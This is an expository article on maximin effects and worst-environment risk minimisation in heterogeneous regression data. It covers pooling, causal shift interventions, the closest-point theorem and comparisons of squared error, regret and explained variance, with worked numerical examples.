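# Maximin effects and worst-environment risk minimisation in heterogeneous data

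## Environments, risk and interventions

Data for a regression often come from several sources, such as hospitals, countries, years or laboratory experiments, and the relation between the predictors and the response can differ between sources. The usual practice is to pool the data and fit one model that does well on average. Worst-environment risk minimisation also fits a single model, but chooses it to perform as well as possible in the source where it does worst. The subject draws on robust statistics, optimisation and causal inference. Some of its methods protect only against the conditions in the training data, while others extend the guarantee to conditions absent from those data.

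A currency forecast shows how pooling can go wrong. In *Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015) used ten years of minute-by-minute prices for twelve financial futures (currencies, shares and commodities) to try to predict the next minute's return on the Euro-Dollar exchange rate. Their 60 predictors were the returns of all twelve instruments in each of the previous five minutes. They fitted a linear model by least squares to two-thirds of the data, more than half a million observations. The model overfitted, which is unexpected with only 60 coefficients and so many observations.

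The forecasts were tracked over time with a running total of each forecast multiplied by the actual return. This total climbs while the forecasts tend to have the right sign and goes flat when they carry no information. For the least squares model, it climbed steeply at the start of the training period and then tailed off, and the model did much worse on the test data than in training. A strong pattern in the early data had dominated the sum that least squares minimises.

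Meinshausen and Bühlmann then cut the training data into three equally long blocks of consecutive observations, a choice they describe as rather arbitrary, and computed the maximin effect, the coefficient vector that maximises the smallest explained variance over the blocks. The running total now rose much more steadily, and performance on the test data was in line with performance in training. They show this in plots for one exchange rate and one split of the data, so it is more an illustration than a test. Still, it points to a kind of overfitting that a larger sample does not fix, since another half million observations from the same years would probably have left the pooled coefficients almost unchanged.

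### Environments, risk and pooling

An environment is a condition (a place, period, subgroup or experiment) under which data follow one distribution. Some papers use the terms group, domain or source instead. Bühlmann (2020), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, separates the observed environments from a larger collection that contains them. For data from ten countries, the larger collection could be all the countries in the world, and for economic data up to today, it could include every future scenario. People often need predictions for the larger collection.

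The risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected squared error there, $R_e(f) = E[(Y^e - f(X^e))^2]$, where $X^e$ is the vector of predictors and $Y^e$ the response. For a linear predictor with coefficient vector $\beta$, multiplying out the square gives

$$R_e(\beta) = E[(Y^e)^2] - 2\beta^\top Z_e + \beta^\top G_e\,\beta .$$

Here $Z_e = E[X^e Y^e]$, and $G_e = E[X^e X^{e\top}]$ is the second-moment matrix. Its diagonal entries are the mean squares of the predictors, and its other entries are their mean pairwise products. When the predictors have mean zero, $G_e$ is their covariance matrix. If $G_e$ is invertible, the best coefficients for environment $e$ alone are $b_e = G_e^{-1} Z_e$.

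Pooled least squares minimises the average squared error over all observed environments together. With $n_e$ observations from environment $e$, the solution in large samples is

$$b_{\text{pool}} = \Big(\sum_e n_e G_e\Big)^{-1} \sum_e n_e G_e\, b_e .$$

The pooled coefficient is a weighted average of the environments' own coefficients, with more weight on environments that have more observations or more widely varying predictors. When all environments have the same size and the same second-moment matrix, it is the plain average. Suppose there is one predictor, with variance 1, and its coefficient is 3 in one environment and −1 in another of equal size. The pooled coefficient is then 1. This has the wrong sign in the second environment, where it adds 4 to the unavoidable squared error, while always predicting zero would add only 1. Pooling still has the lower average error, because in the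 first environment it adds 4 while predicting zero adds 9.

### Two ways for environments to differ

The joint distribution of predictors and response is the product of the distribution of the predictors and the distribution of the response given the predictors. A change in the first is called covariate shift, and a change in the second is called concept shift.

Both kinds of shift occur between hospitals. In the eICU database, which holds records of over 200,000 admissions to American intensive care units, *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) identifies one hospital with younger patients than usual and another with older ones. A model from a third hospital would be applied to a different mix of patients at each, which is covariate shift. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) attributes covariate shift to differences in how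 centres select patients and in who is available for selection. Concept shift can arise when two centres differ in their standard of care, or when an unmeasured factor such as a genomic alteration is more common at one of them, so that patients with identical records have different prospects.

For linear models, a covariate shift can look like a change in the relation between predictors and response. The shift leaves the best coefficients unchanged if the true relation is linear and stays the same, but if the relation is curved, the best straight line depends on the distribution of the predictors. For example, the best line for $y = x^2$ has slope 1 when $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and slope 3 when $x$ is uniform between 1 and 2.

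Concept shift appears to be the more common problem in practice, at least in tabular data. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations and found that changes in the response given the predictors were the most prevalent. According to slides on the study from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, a model did significantly worse in a new setting than in its own in 169 cases, and a change of this type was the main reason in 80% of them. Five datasets are a small sample, however. The slides also include a warning against expecting a single model to do well everywhere once the relation between predictors and response changes. This applies to any method in the field, including worst-environment methods, which fit a single model but can limit how badly it does under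 concept shift.

### The worst-case problem

Nearly all the methods are versions of one optimisation problem:

$$\inf_{f}\ \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ R_P(f).$$

The uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ contains the distributions over which the guarantee is meant to hold, and $R_P(f)$ is the risk of $f$ when the data follow $P$. (The symbols inf and sup stand for minimum and maximum, and also cover cases where no single best or worst element exists.) The goal is to choose the predictor with the smallest worst-case risk, meaning its risk under the distribution in $\mathcal{P}$ where it does worst. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) survey the general theory in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, where $\mathcal{P}$ is called the ambiguity set. The minimax idea is much older. Abraham Wald defined risk functions and minimax decision rules in a 1939 paper (MacTutor, *Abraham Wald*), and in 1964 Peter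 Huber applied minimax reasoning to samples that mix good data with arbitrary contamination.

Methods differ partly in their choice of uncertainty set. If the set contains only the distribution of the pooled training data, the problem reduces to pooled least squares. Early work in optimisation used all distributions with a given mean and variance. Kuhn and colleagues point out that such a set always includes implausible distributions, since very different distributions can share the same mean and variance. Later work often uses every distribution within some distance of the data.

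Separate environments make another choice of set possible, because they show how the distribution has moved. The simplest set is the list of observed environments. Adding all their mixtures does not change the worst-case risk, because a fixed predictor's risk under a mixture is a weighted average of its risks in the environments, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. A bolder option is to treat the differences between the observed environments as a guide to future differences, and to include larger shifts in the same directions. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, describe the trade-off in choosing the size of the set. The predictor does badly once conditions change if the set is too small, but a set that is too large makes it give up accuracy to guard against events that will not happen.

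The other choice is how to score each environment. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026) compare three scores in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*: squared error, explained variance, which compares squared error with the error of always predicting zero, and regret, which compares it with the error of the best predictor for that environment. All three lead to the same predictor when there is only one environment, because the benchmark is then a constant. The benchmark varies across multiple environments, so the choice of score can change which one counts as the worst.

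### A small causal model

When the uncertainty set consists of interventions, describing it takes a model of how the data arise. A linear structural equation model writes each variable as a linear function of its direct causes plus noise. Take three variables:

$$X_1 = \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + \varepsilon_2 .$$

The noise terms are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. For example, $X_1$ could be rainfall, $Y$ the level of a river and $X_2$ the reading of a gauge in the river, each measured from its average. The equations describe effects that run in one direction. Rain raises the river and the river raises the gauge reading, but tampering with the gauge does not change the river's level.

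A causal parent of $Y$ is a variable that appears on the right-hand side of the equation for $Y$. Here $X_1$ is the only one, and $X_2$ is a child of $Y$. The causal parameter is the vector of the predictors' coefficients in that equation, which is $(1, 0)$. The difference $X_2 - X_1$ equals $\varepsilon_Y + \varepsilon_2$, and the best guess of $\varepsilon_Y$ from that sum is half of it. The best prediction of $Y$ is therefore the average of $X_1$ and $X_2$, so least squares gives the coefficients $(1/2, 1/2)$, with risk $1/2$. The causal parameter gives the gauge $X_2$ zero weight and has risk 1.

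A shift intervention adds a random quantity to the predictors and leaves the mechanism that produces the response alone:

$$X_1 = \varepsilon_1 + A_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + \varepsilon_2 + A_2 .$$

The shifts $A_1$ and $A_2$ are uncorrelated with the noise. A change in rainfall leaves the least squares predictor's error at $(\varepsilon_Y - \varepsilon_2)/2$, because the river and the gauge both follow the rainfall. A disturbance of the gauge changes the error to $(\varepsilon_Y - \varepsilon_2 - A_2)/2$ and raises the risk to $1/2 + E[A_2^2]/4$. Once $E[A_2^2]$ exceeds 2, least squares does worse than the causal parameter, whose risk stays at 1 under every shift of this kind.

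The best way to predict $Y$ from both predictors changes even though the mechanism for $Y$ stays the same. With $E[A_2^2] = 2$ the gauge is less informative, and the best coefficients move from $(1/2, 1/2)$ to $(3/4, 1/4)$. So an intervention on the predictors alone can produce a concept shift if it affects a variable downstream of the response. The terminology in the literature can hide this. Kania and Wit (2022), in *Causal Regularization*, call every such intervention a covariate shift, meaning that it acts on the covariates.

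Their general model has any number of predictors, which may also influence one another:

$$\begin{pmatrix} Y \\ X \end{pmatrix} = B \begin{pmatrix} Y \\ X \end{pmatrix} + \varepsilon + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ A \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $B$ holds the causal coefficients. Both $B$ and the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon$ are the same in every environment. The zero at the top means that no environment acts directly on the response. Kania and Wit write that this assumption is hard to relax in their setting. Rothenhäusler and colleagues use a broader notion of shift that can also act on the response and on hidden variables.

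A hidden confounder is an unobserved variable that influences both a predictor and the response. In the river example it could be air temperature, if warm weather brings rain and also melts snow upstream. Let $H$ be this variable, with variance 1, and let $X_1 = H + \varepsilon_1$ and $Y = X_1 + H + \varepsilon_Y$. A regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone has slope 1.5, although the causal coefficient is still 1, because high rainfall is also a sign of warm weather. In a place where $H$ has variance 4, the slope is 1.8. Changing only the variance of $H$ therefore changes both the distribution of the predictor and its relation to the response.

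In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue that such changes are widespread in real tabular data. In one of their simulations, the mean of the hidden confounder differs between environments. The response increases with the predictor within every environment, but the pooled regression line slopes downwards, an instance of Simpson's paradox.

With several predictors, the strength of a shift $A$ is a matrix, $E[AA^\top]$, so comparing shifts requires an order on matrices. For two such matrices, $M \preceq N$ means that $u^\top M u \le u^\top N u$ for every vector $u$, or equivalently that $N - M$ is positive semidefinite. The shift behind $M$ then has no larger mean square than the shift behind $N$ in any direction. Some pairs cannot be ordered this way. For example, a strong shift in rainfall alone is neither weaker nor stronger than a mild shift in the gauge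 alone.

An uncertainty set can then contain every future shift $\tilde A$ with $E[\tilde A \tilde A^\top] \preceq s\,E[AA^\top]$, where $A$ is the shift in the training data and $s$ is the shift strength. If the gauge never shifted in training, its entry on the right-hand side is zero for every finite $s$, so the set never includes a faulty gauge.

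## The maximin effect: the best guaranteed explained variance

Meinshausen and Bühlmann defined the maximin effect for a linear model in which only the coefficients change between environments. In environment $e$,

$$Y^e = X^{e\top} b_e + \varepsilon^e, \qquad E[X^e\varepsilon^e] = 0, \qquad E[X^e X^{e\top}] = \Sigma .$$

All variables have mean zero, and the predictors' covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is the same in every environment. The original formulation also covers data that are not already divided into environments. Each observation has its own coefficient vector, drawn independently of the predictors from an unknown distribution, and the worst case ranges over all possible values of this vector. The formulation therefore covers both ten hospitals with ten coefficient vectors and a single time series whose coefficients drift. An analyst can exclude very rare values by restricting the worst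 case to a region that contains the coefficients with, for example, 95% probability.

The explained variance of a coefficient vector $\beta$ in environment $e$ is then

$$V_e(\beta) = E[(Y^e)^2] - E[(Y^e - X^{e\top}\beta)^2] = 2\beta^\top\Sigma\, b_e - \beta^\top\Sigma\,\beta .$$

The noise variance cancels, because it adds the same amount to both squared errors. In symbols, the maximin effect is

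$$b^* = \arg\max_\beta\ \min_e\ V_e(\beta).$$

If a single predictor has variance 1 and its true coefficients in two environments are 1 and 3, a coefficient $\beta$ explains a variance of $2\beta - \beta^2$ in the first environment and $6\beta - \beta^2$ in the second. The first is smaller for every positive $\beta$ and peaks at $\beta = 1$. The maximin effect is therefore 1, which explains a variance of 1 in the first environment and 5 (out of a possible 9) in the second. If the environments have equal size, the pooled coefficient is 2, which explains nothing in the first environment and 8 in the second.

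For several predictors it helps to think in distances. Write $\langle u, v\rangle = u^\top\Sigma v$ and $\|u\|^2 = u^\top\Sigma u$. The second quantity is the squared Sigma norm of $u$, which equals the mean square of the predictions $X^\top u$. Completing the square gives

$$V_e(\beta) = \|b_e\|^2 - \|\beta - b_e\|^2 .$$

Explained variance in environment $e$ is largest at $\beta = b_e$ and falls with the squared distance from $b_e$, reaching zero when $\beta$ is as far from $b_e$ as the origin is. The vectors that beat the zero prediction in environment $e$ therefore fill a ball centred at $b_e$ with the origin on its surface. A vector that beats the zero prediction in every environment must lie inside all of these balls.

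### The closest-point theorem

The convex hull $H$ of the coefficient vectors is the set of all their weighted averages $\sum_e w_e b_e$, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one. For two environments it is a line segment, and for three it is usually a triangle. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that, when $\Sigma$ is invertible, the maximin effect is the point of the hull closest to the origin:

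$$b^* = \arg\min_{b\in H}\ b^\top\Sigma\, b .$$

The proof takes three steps. The first uses the explained variance of $\beta$ when the true coefficients are $b$, which is $V(\beta, b) = 2\langle\beta, b\rangle - \|\beta\|^2$. For fixed $\beta$, this is linear in $b$ apart from a constant. So, as with mixtures of environments, the worst case over the whole hull is no worse than the worst case over the listed environments.

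Next, let $b^*$ be the point of $H$ with the smallest norm, and let $b$ be any other point of $H$. The segment between them stays inside $H$, so moving a fraction $\nu$ of the way from $b^*$ to $b$ cannot reduce the norm:

$$\|b^* + \nu(b - b^*)\|^2 - \|b^*\|^2 = 2\nu\langle b^*, b - b^*\rangle + \nu^2\|b - b^*\|^2 \ \ge\ 0 .$$

Dividing by $\nu$ and letting it shrink to zero leaves the projection inequality

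$$\langle b^*, b\rangle \ \ge\ \|b^*\|^2 \qquad\text{for every } b \in H .$$

It follows that $V(b^*, b) = 2\langle b^*, b\rangle - \|b^*\|^2 \ge \|b^*\|^2$. Using $b^*$ as the predictor guarantees an explained variance of at least $\|b^*\|^2$.

The last step shows that no other vector guarantees as much. Whatever $\beta$ the analyst picks, the adversary can answer with $b = b^*$, and then

$$V(\beta, b^*) = \|b^*\|^2 - \|\beta - b^*\|^2 ,$$

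which is below $\|b^*\|^2$ unless $\beta = b^*$. So $b^*$ is the unique maximin effect, and the best guaranteed explained variance is exactly its squared norm.

The projection inequality also shows which environments limit the guarantee. If $b^*$ is a weighted average of several $b_e$, each environment with a positive weight satisfies the inequality with equality, since otherwise the weighted average of the left-hand sides would exceed $\|b^*\|^2$. The maximin effect therefore explains the same variance, $\|b^*\|^2$, in all of those environments and at least as much in the others. The weights that give $b^*$ minimise $\sum_{e,e'} w_e w_{e'}\, b_e^\top\Sigma\, b_{e'}$, which is a quadratic programme with as many unknowns as environments. *Magging* (Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2014) turns this into an estimator by plugging in fitted models.

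The argument also holds for nonlinear predictors. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, replace $b_e$ with the regression function $f_e(x) = E[Y^e \mid X^e = x]$ and the squared norm with the mean square of a function's predictions. If the candidate functions form a convex set that contains every $f_e$, the best guaranteed predictor is again whichever weighted average of the $f_e$ has the smallest mean square.

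The theorem requires the predictors to have the same covariance matrix in every environment. If the coefficients are again 1 and 3, but the predictor has variance 9 in the first environment and 1 in the second, the explained variances are $9(2\beta - \beta^2)$ and $6\beta - \beta^2$. At $\beta = 1$, the hull's closest point to zero, they are 9 and 5. Raising $\beta$ to 1.5 makes both equal to 6.75, which is the best possible guarantee.

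When nonlinear functions are allowed, the best worst-case function may not be a weighted average of the environments' regression functions, even if the predictor has equal variance in every environment. In an example by Freni and colleagues, the slopes in three environments are 3, −3 and 2. The predictor is positive 90% of the time in the first and third environments and negative 90% of the time in the second, but its mean square is the same in all three. Among weighted averages of the three lines, the zero function has the smallest worst-case squared error, 49. A bent line with slope 2.4 to the right of zero and −2.4 to the left reduces this error to 18.28, because a negative value of the predictor suggests that the observation comes from the second environment. The bent line also has an explained variance of at least 10.24 in each environment, whereas no straight line through the origin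 guarantees more than zero.

### The original example

Meinshausen and Bühlmann illustrate the maximin effect with two independent standard normal predictors, so $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix and the Sigma norm is ordinary length. The coefficient vector is $(1, \eta)$, where $\eta$ varies uniformly between −4 and 6, so the effect of the second predictor can be large in either direction.

Pooled least squares finds the average coefficient vector, $(1, 1)$. The hull is the line segment from $(1, -4)$ to $(1, 6)$. The maximin effect is the hull's closest point to the origin, $(1, 0)$, which keeps the stable first coefficient and sets the second to zero.

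Putting both vectors into the formula for explained variance gives

$$V\big((1,1),(1,\eta)\big) = 2\eta, \qquad V\big((1,0),(1,\eta)\big) = 1 .$$

The pooled predictor's explained variance runs from −8 to 12, with an average of 2. It does worse than predicting zero whenever $\eta$ is negative, which is 40% of the time, and its predictions are negatively correlated with the response when $\eta$ is below −1. The maximin effect explains exactly 1 for every $\eta$, so it gives up half of the pooled predictor's average in exchange for the guarantee. A separate model for each value of $\eta$ could explain $1 + \eta^2$, which averages about 10.3, far more than either predictor's average.

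The result is this simple partly because the predictors are uncorrelated. If their correlation is 0.5 instead, the squared norm of $(1, \eta)$ is $1 + \eta + \eta^2$, which is smallest at $\eta = -0.5$, so the maximin effect is $(1, -0.5)$. Its predictions, $X_1 - 0.5X_2$, are the part of the first predictor that is uncorrelated with the second. The unstable effect of $X_2$ therefore does not change the explained variance, which is 0.75 for every value of $\eta$.

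### When the effect vanishes

If the hull contains the origin, its closest point to the origin is the origin itself, so the maximin effect and the best guaranteed explained variance are both zero. This happens in the example where a single predictor has coefficient 3 in one environment and −1 in the other.

A vanishing effect has a strong implication. If some weights give $\sum_e w_e b_e = 0$, then for any vector $\beta$ the weighted average of the explained variances is

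$$\sum_e w_e V_e(\beta) = 2\Big\langle \beta, \sum_e w_e b_e\Big\rangle - \|\beta\|^2 = -\|\beta\|^2 .$$

At least one environment must be at or below this average. So every nonzero linear predictor does worse than predicting zero in some environment, including pooled least squares unless its coefficients are all zero. Meinshausen and Bühlmann therefore treat a maximin effect of zero as a warning that a standard regression analysis may mislead. The warning applies to using one linear model for all environments, and the predictors may still be very informative within each one.

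The absence of this warning gives little reassurance, especially with few environments, because the hull can contain the origin only if the coefficient vectors are linearly dependent. With two environments and two predictors, the origin has to lie exactly on the segment between two points, which almost never happens. Suppose $\Sigma$ is the identity and the coefficient vectors are $(2, 0.1)$ and $(-1, 0.1)$. The first coefficient changes sign between environments, and the pooled vector $(0.5, 0.1)$ has an explained variance of −1.24 in the second environment. Yet the maximin effect is $(0, 0.1)$, not zero. A better warning sign is that its guaranteed explained variance is only 0.01, while models fitted separately to each environment would explain 4.01 and 1.01.

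Zero has this special role because explained variance uses the zero prediction as its baseline. With another baseline vector $c$, the same proof gives the point of the hull closest to $c$. Meinshausen and Bühlmann considered the pooled coefficients as a baseline but rejected them. When $\Sigma$ is common, the pooled coefficients lie inside the hull, so the closest point is the baseline itself. The guaranteed improvement is then zero, which means that no linear predictor beats pooled least squares in every environment. Scoring environments by squared error or regret removes the special role of zero and generally leads to a different predictor.

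### Adding an environment

Adding an environment either enlarges the convex hull or leaves it unchanged. The smallest norm over the hull therefore cannot increase, so the maximin effect either stays where it is or moves closer to the origin, and the guaranteed explained variance cannot rise.

Bühlmann and Meinshausen describe when a new environment changes the maximin effect. The condition uses the plane through $b^*$ that is perpendicular, in the $\Sigma$ inner product, to the line from the origin to $b^*$. If the new coefficient vector $b_{\text{new}}$ lies on this plane or beyond it, so that $\langle b^*, b_{\text{new}}\rangle \ge \|b^*\|^2$, the maximin effect stays the same, however far away the new vector is. If it lies on the origin's side, the effect changes. In the original example, the plane is the vertical line where the first coefficient equals 1. An environment with coefficients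 $(1000, -500)$ would leave the maximin effect at $(1, 0)$, while the pooled coefficients could shift a long way. For the same reason, the guarantee extends beyond the hull to any future environment on the far side of the plane, provided that $\Sigma$ stays the same.

Bühlmann and Meinshausen call this an excellent robustness feature. Outlying environments, however extreme, cannot inflate the maximin effect, but a single one can reduce it to zero. If one of ten hospitals recorded the response with the wrong sign, and its true coefficient vector were the same as another hospital's, the hull would contain two opposite vectors and hence the origin, so the maximin effect would be zero.

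The shrinkage applies to the vector's norm, so a single coefficient can still grow. Suppose $\Sigma$ is again the identity and the only environment has coefficients $(1, 0)$. Adding a second environment with coefficients $(0, 1)$ moves the maximin effect from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$. Its squared norm falls from 1 to 0.5, but its second coefficient rises from 0 to 0.5.

### Non-zero coefficients and shared signs

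The literature often interprets the maximin effect one coefficient at a time. Meinshausen and Bühlmann write that it sets to zero effects that can take opposite signs. *Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2015) describes it as "the effect that is common among all groups" and says that it leaves out effects present in only some of them. *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (Guo, 2020) takes a significant maximin coefficient to mean that the variable's effect has the same sign in every population.

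One direction of this interpretation is correct. If a predictor has a positive coefficient in every environment, its maximin coefficient is also positive, because the maximin effect is a weighted average of the environments' coefficients. The maximin coefficient is then at least as large as the smallest of these coefficients. This holds for any $\Sigma$, and the same argument works for negative coefficients.

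The converse already fails with two predictors. Suppose $\Sigma$ is the identity and the coefficient vectors are $(1, 1)$ and $(3, -0.5)$. Their inner product is 2.5, which is greater than the squared norm of $(1, 1)$, 2. By the projection inequality, $(1, 1)$ is the closest point to the origin in their convex hull and is therefore the maximin effect. Its second coefficient is 1, even though the second predictor's effect changes sign between the environments.

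The explained variance splits into one part for each predictor here, because the predictors are uncorrelated:

| Environment | Part from first predictor | Part from second predictor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $(3, -0.5)$ | 5 | −2 | 3 |

The second predictor lowers the explained variance in the second environment, but the first predictor explains enough there to keep the total above 2. The first environment is the worst case, and both predictors increase its explained variance. Setting the second coefficient to zero would raise the second environment's total to 5 but lower the first environment's to 1, reducing the guaranteed explained variance. The maximin effect would still be $(1, 1)$ if the second environment's coefficients were $(3, -1)$, which exactly reverses the second effect.

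A predictor can have a non-zero maximin coefficient even if it has an effect in only one group. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and Bühlmann simulate data in which each group has its own active predictor, with a coefficient of 1, and all other coefficients are zero. With three groups and three independent predictors of variance 1, the maximin effect is $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$.

The coefficient-wise interpretation is valid in special cases. With a single predictor, the maximin effect is non-zero exactly when the coefficient has the same non-zero sign in all environments. Wang and colleagues give another case, in which the regression function is the sum of a component shared by all sources and a component scattered around zero. The robust predictor then keeps only the shared component. This result is exact only if some weighted average of the scattered components is zero, and that condition is sufficient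 if these components are also uncorrelated with the shared one. The original example with coefficients $(1, \eta)$ meets both conditions when its predictors are uncorrelated.

When the maximin effect is not zero, the projection inequality implies that its predictions $X^\top b^*$ correlate positively with the response in every environment. Meinshausen and Bühlmann give an equivalent definition. Among all vectors whose predictions are never negatively correlated with their residuals, the maximin effect is the one with the largest predictions. Such predictions may capture too little of the signal, but scaling them down would not reduce the squared error in any environment. The positive correlation concerns only the combined prediction, so an analyst has to compare the coefficients fitted in the separate environments to find out whether a particular coefficient keeps its sign.

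## Squared error, explained variance or regret: how the worst environment is judged

Explained variance compares every predictor with the zero prediction, so the maximin effect is the point in the convex hull closest to zero. Other worst-case methods use a different comparison, or none, and can give a different predictor on the same data.

Let $\sigma_e^2$ be the smallest squared error that any linear predictor can reach in environment $e$. It is usually called the noise variance, although it also includes the influence of unmeasured predictors and of any curvature that a straight line misses. With $\|u\|_e^2 = u^\top G_e u$, the three scores for a coefficient vector $\beta$ are

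$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{squared error:}\quad & \|\beta - b_e\|_e^2 + \sigma_e^2,\\
\text{regret:}\quad & \|\beta - b_e\|_e^2,\\
\text{negative explained variance:}\quad & \|\beta - b_e\|_e^2 - \|b_e\|_e^2 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The three scores differ only by a constant for each environment, which does not depend on $\beta$. These constants shift the average over environments by the same amount for every $\beta$, so pooled least squares minimises the average of each score. However, they can change which $\beta$ minimises the maximum, because they help determine which environment is the worst.

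Squared error and regret therefore give the same worst-case predictor if the noise variance is equal in all environments. Squared error and explained variance give the same predictor if the response has the same variance in every environment, and regret and explained variance do so if the best linear predictor explains the same amount of variance in every environment.

### A three-environment example

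Suppose three environments of equal size have the same noise variance and two uncorrelated predictors, each with variance 1. The coefficients are $(1, -1)$ in two environments and $(1, 3)$ in the third, so the first predictor's effect is stable while the second's changes sign.

Pooled least squares gives the average, $(1, 1/3)$. Minimising the largest regret gives $(1, 1)$, the midpoint between the two coefficient vectors. Minimising the largest squared error gives the same result because the noise is equal. The maximin effect is $(1, 0)$.

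| Predictor | Explained variance in $(1,-1)$ | Explained variance in $(1,3)$ | Regret in $(1,-1)$ | Regret in $(1,3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, $(1, 1/3)$ | 0.22 | 2.89 | 1.78 | 7.11 |
| Minimax regret, $(1, 1)$ | −2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Maximin, $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The minimax regret predictor does worse than predicting zero in two of the three environments. The maximin effect does not do worse than predicting zero in any of them, but in the third environment it explains a variance of only 1 out of a possible 10. Averaged over the three environments, the regret is 3.56 for pooling, 3.67 for the maximin effect and 4 for minimax regret.

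The worst-case predictors do not depend on how many environments share the same coefficients. With a hundred environments at $(1, -1)$ and one at $(1, 3)$, only the pooled vector would change, to about $(1, -0.96)$.

### Where the three solutions lie

A single calculation gives all three worst-case predictors when the environments share a second-moment matrix $\Sigma$. Write each score as $\|\beta - b_e\|^2 + a_e$, where the constant $a_e$ is $\sigma_e^2$, 0 or $-\|b_e\|^2$. The largest score over environments equals the largest weighted average of the scores, over all weights $w_e$ that are non-negative and sum to one. Since the scores are convex in $\beta$ and the average is linear in the weights, the order of minimising and maximising can be swapped. For fixed weights the best $\beta$ is the weighted average $\bar b_w = \sum_e w_e b_e$. What remains is to choose the weights that maximise

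$$\sum_e w_e\big(a_e + \|b_e\|^2\big) - \|\bar b_w\|^2 .$$

For explained variance, the sum is zero, so the weights minimise $\|\bar b_w\|^2$, as in the closest-point theorem. For regret, the expression is the weighted variance of the coefficient vectors around their mean. Squared error adds the weighted average of the noise variances to this, which shifts weight towards noisy environments.

*Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes the regret solution as the centre of the smallest ball, in the $\Sigma$ norm, that contains every $b_e$. The squared radius is the largest regret, and the environments on the surface are the worst cases. Unless all the coefficient vectors are equal, at least two environments lie on the surface, so the solution depends on more than one environment, whereas the maximin effect can be determined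 by a single environment if its coefficient vector is the point of the hull closest to the origin.

Even if the second-moment matrices differ, each worst-case solution has the same form as pooled least squares, $\big(\sum_e w_e G_e\big)^{-1}\sum_e w_e G_e b_e$. The weights come from the worst-case problem instead of the sample sizes.

### When the noisiest environment dominates

Unequal noise changes the squared-error solution in the three-environment example. If the noise variance is $\sigma_A^2$ in the environments at $(1, -1)$ and $\sigma_B^2$ in the one at $(1, 3)$, the solution is $(1, t)$ with

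$$t = 1 + \frac{\sigma_B^2 - \sigma_A^2}{8},$$

as long as $t$ stays between −1 and 3. Noise variances of 1 and 9 give $(1, 2)$, with a squared error of 10 everywhere. Once the difference reaches 16, the solution is $(1, 3)$, exactly the coefficients of the noisy environment. The regret in the other two is then 16, and their explained variance is −14. The minimax regret predictor and the maximin effect do not move at all, since neither depends on the noise variances.

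Mo and colleagues give the general condition for this degeneration. The squared-error solution is $b_k$ whenever

$$\sigma_k^2 \ \ge\ \max_{l\ne k}\ \big\{\|b_k - b_l\|_l^2 + \sigma_l^2\big\}.$$

In words, the noise in environment $k$ is at least as large as $b_k$'s total error in any other environment. Freni and colleagues show that the same thing happens with nonlinear regression functions when the predictors have the same distribution in every environment.

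*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an even simpler example. The task is to estimate the mean of a quantity with a single number, either 0.3 or 0.6. The quantity is always 0.1 in one population, and in the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The estimate 0.3 has an expected squared error of 0.04 in the first population and 0.29 in the second, while 0.6 has errors of 0.25 and 0.26. Minimising the larger error selects 0.6, because noise in the second population adds 0.25 to the error of either estimate. However, the error of 0.6 is up to 0.21 higher than that of the better estimate for the same population, while the error of 0.3 is at most 0.03 higher.

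A group can have high noise because fewer variables were recorded for it, even if each was measured well. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) considers patients who have had different medical tests. If two groups come from the same population and one has extra tests, the best achievable loss in that group is no higher than in the other. A method that minimises the largest raw loss may therefore concentrate on patients with few tests, even if no model could predict their outcomes better.

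### What the guarantee covers

Freni and colleagues prove that, for all three scores and any predictor, the worst score over all mixtures of the training distributions equals the worst score over the training environments. This holds even when the covariates have different distributions in different environments.

For squared error and explained variance, this follows from the earlier averaging argument. Regret needs one more step because its benchmark also changes. The best single predictor for a mixture cannot do better than a separate best predictor for each component. The benchmark error in the mixture is therefore at least the weighted average of the separate benchmark errors, so the regret is at most the weighted average of the separate regrets. The mixture's regret can be much lower than that average. In an equal mixture of data from $(1, -1)$ and $(1, 3)$, the vector $(1, 1)$ is the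 best linear predictor and has zero regret, although its regret is 4 in each component.

A new hospital where every patient follows the intermediate coefficients $(1, 1)$ is different from a mixture in which half the patients follow $(1, -1)$ and half follow $(1, 3)$. If the distribution of the predictors does not change, the guarantee extends to such a hospital and to every other environment whose regression function is a weighted average of the training ones. For regret, the class of candidate predictors must also contain all these weighted averages.

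The extension holds for explained variance and regret whatever the noise levels, but it can fail for squared error if the noise levels differ. A new hospital could have the same regression function as the noisiest training hospital but even more noise. If a predictor's largest squared error in training was at the noisiest hospital, its squared error at the new hospital would be larger still.

The condition on the predictors matters for all three scores. In the example, the regret of $(1, 1)$ in an environment with coefficients $(1, 3)$ is 4 if the second predictor has variance 1 there, but 16 if it has variance 4.

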